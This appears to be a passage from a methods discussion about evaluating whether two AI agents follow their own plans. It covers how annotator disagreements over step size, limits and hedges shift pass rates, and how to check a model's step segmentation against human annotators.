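More than half of the differences concern step size, but they change only one verdict, while the five differences about limits change five verdicts. This team should spend its time on clearer rules for limits and triggers, even though step size would look like the main problem in an overall agreement score. The size differences would matter more under a score that averages over steps.

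The totals conceal a larger effect.

| | First annotator's lists | Second annotator's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A passes | 32 of 50 (64%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Agent B passes | 28 of 50 (56%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

Agent A follows its plans better than the other agent under one set of lists and worse under the other set, though the plans and actions are the same. With 50 runs each, either lead could be due to chance. But nine of Agent A's verdicts changed between the two sets, eight of them from pass to fail, and a split that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time if both directions were equally likely. Perhaps Agent A hedges more, and the second annotator reads its hedges as firm promises. The team can't say which agent is more faithful to its plans until it decides whether a hedge counts as a promise. If it can't decide, it should publish both results.

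The team can check a model's lists the same way it would check a third annotator's. Fournier and Inkpen suggest calculating agreement among the people first, then again with the program included. If agreement drops, the program divides the text less reliably than the people do. The team should also recompute the verdicts using the model's lists, since a model that agrees well on step size may still leave out the limits.
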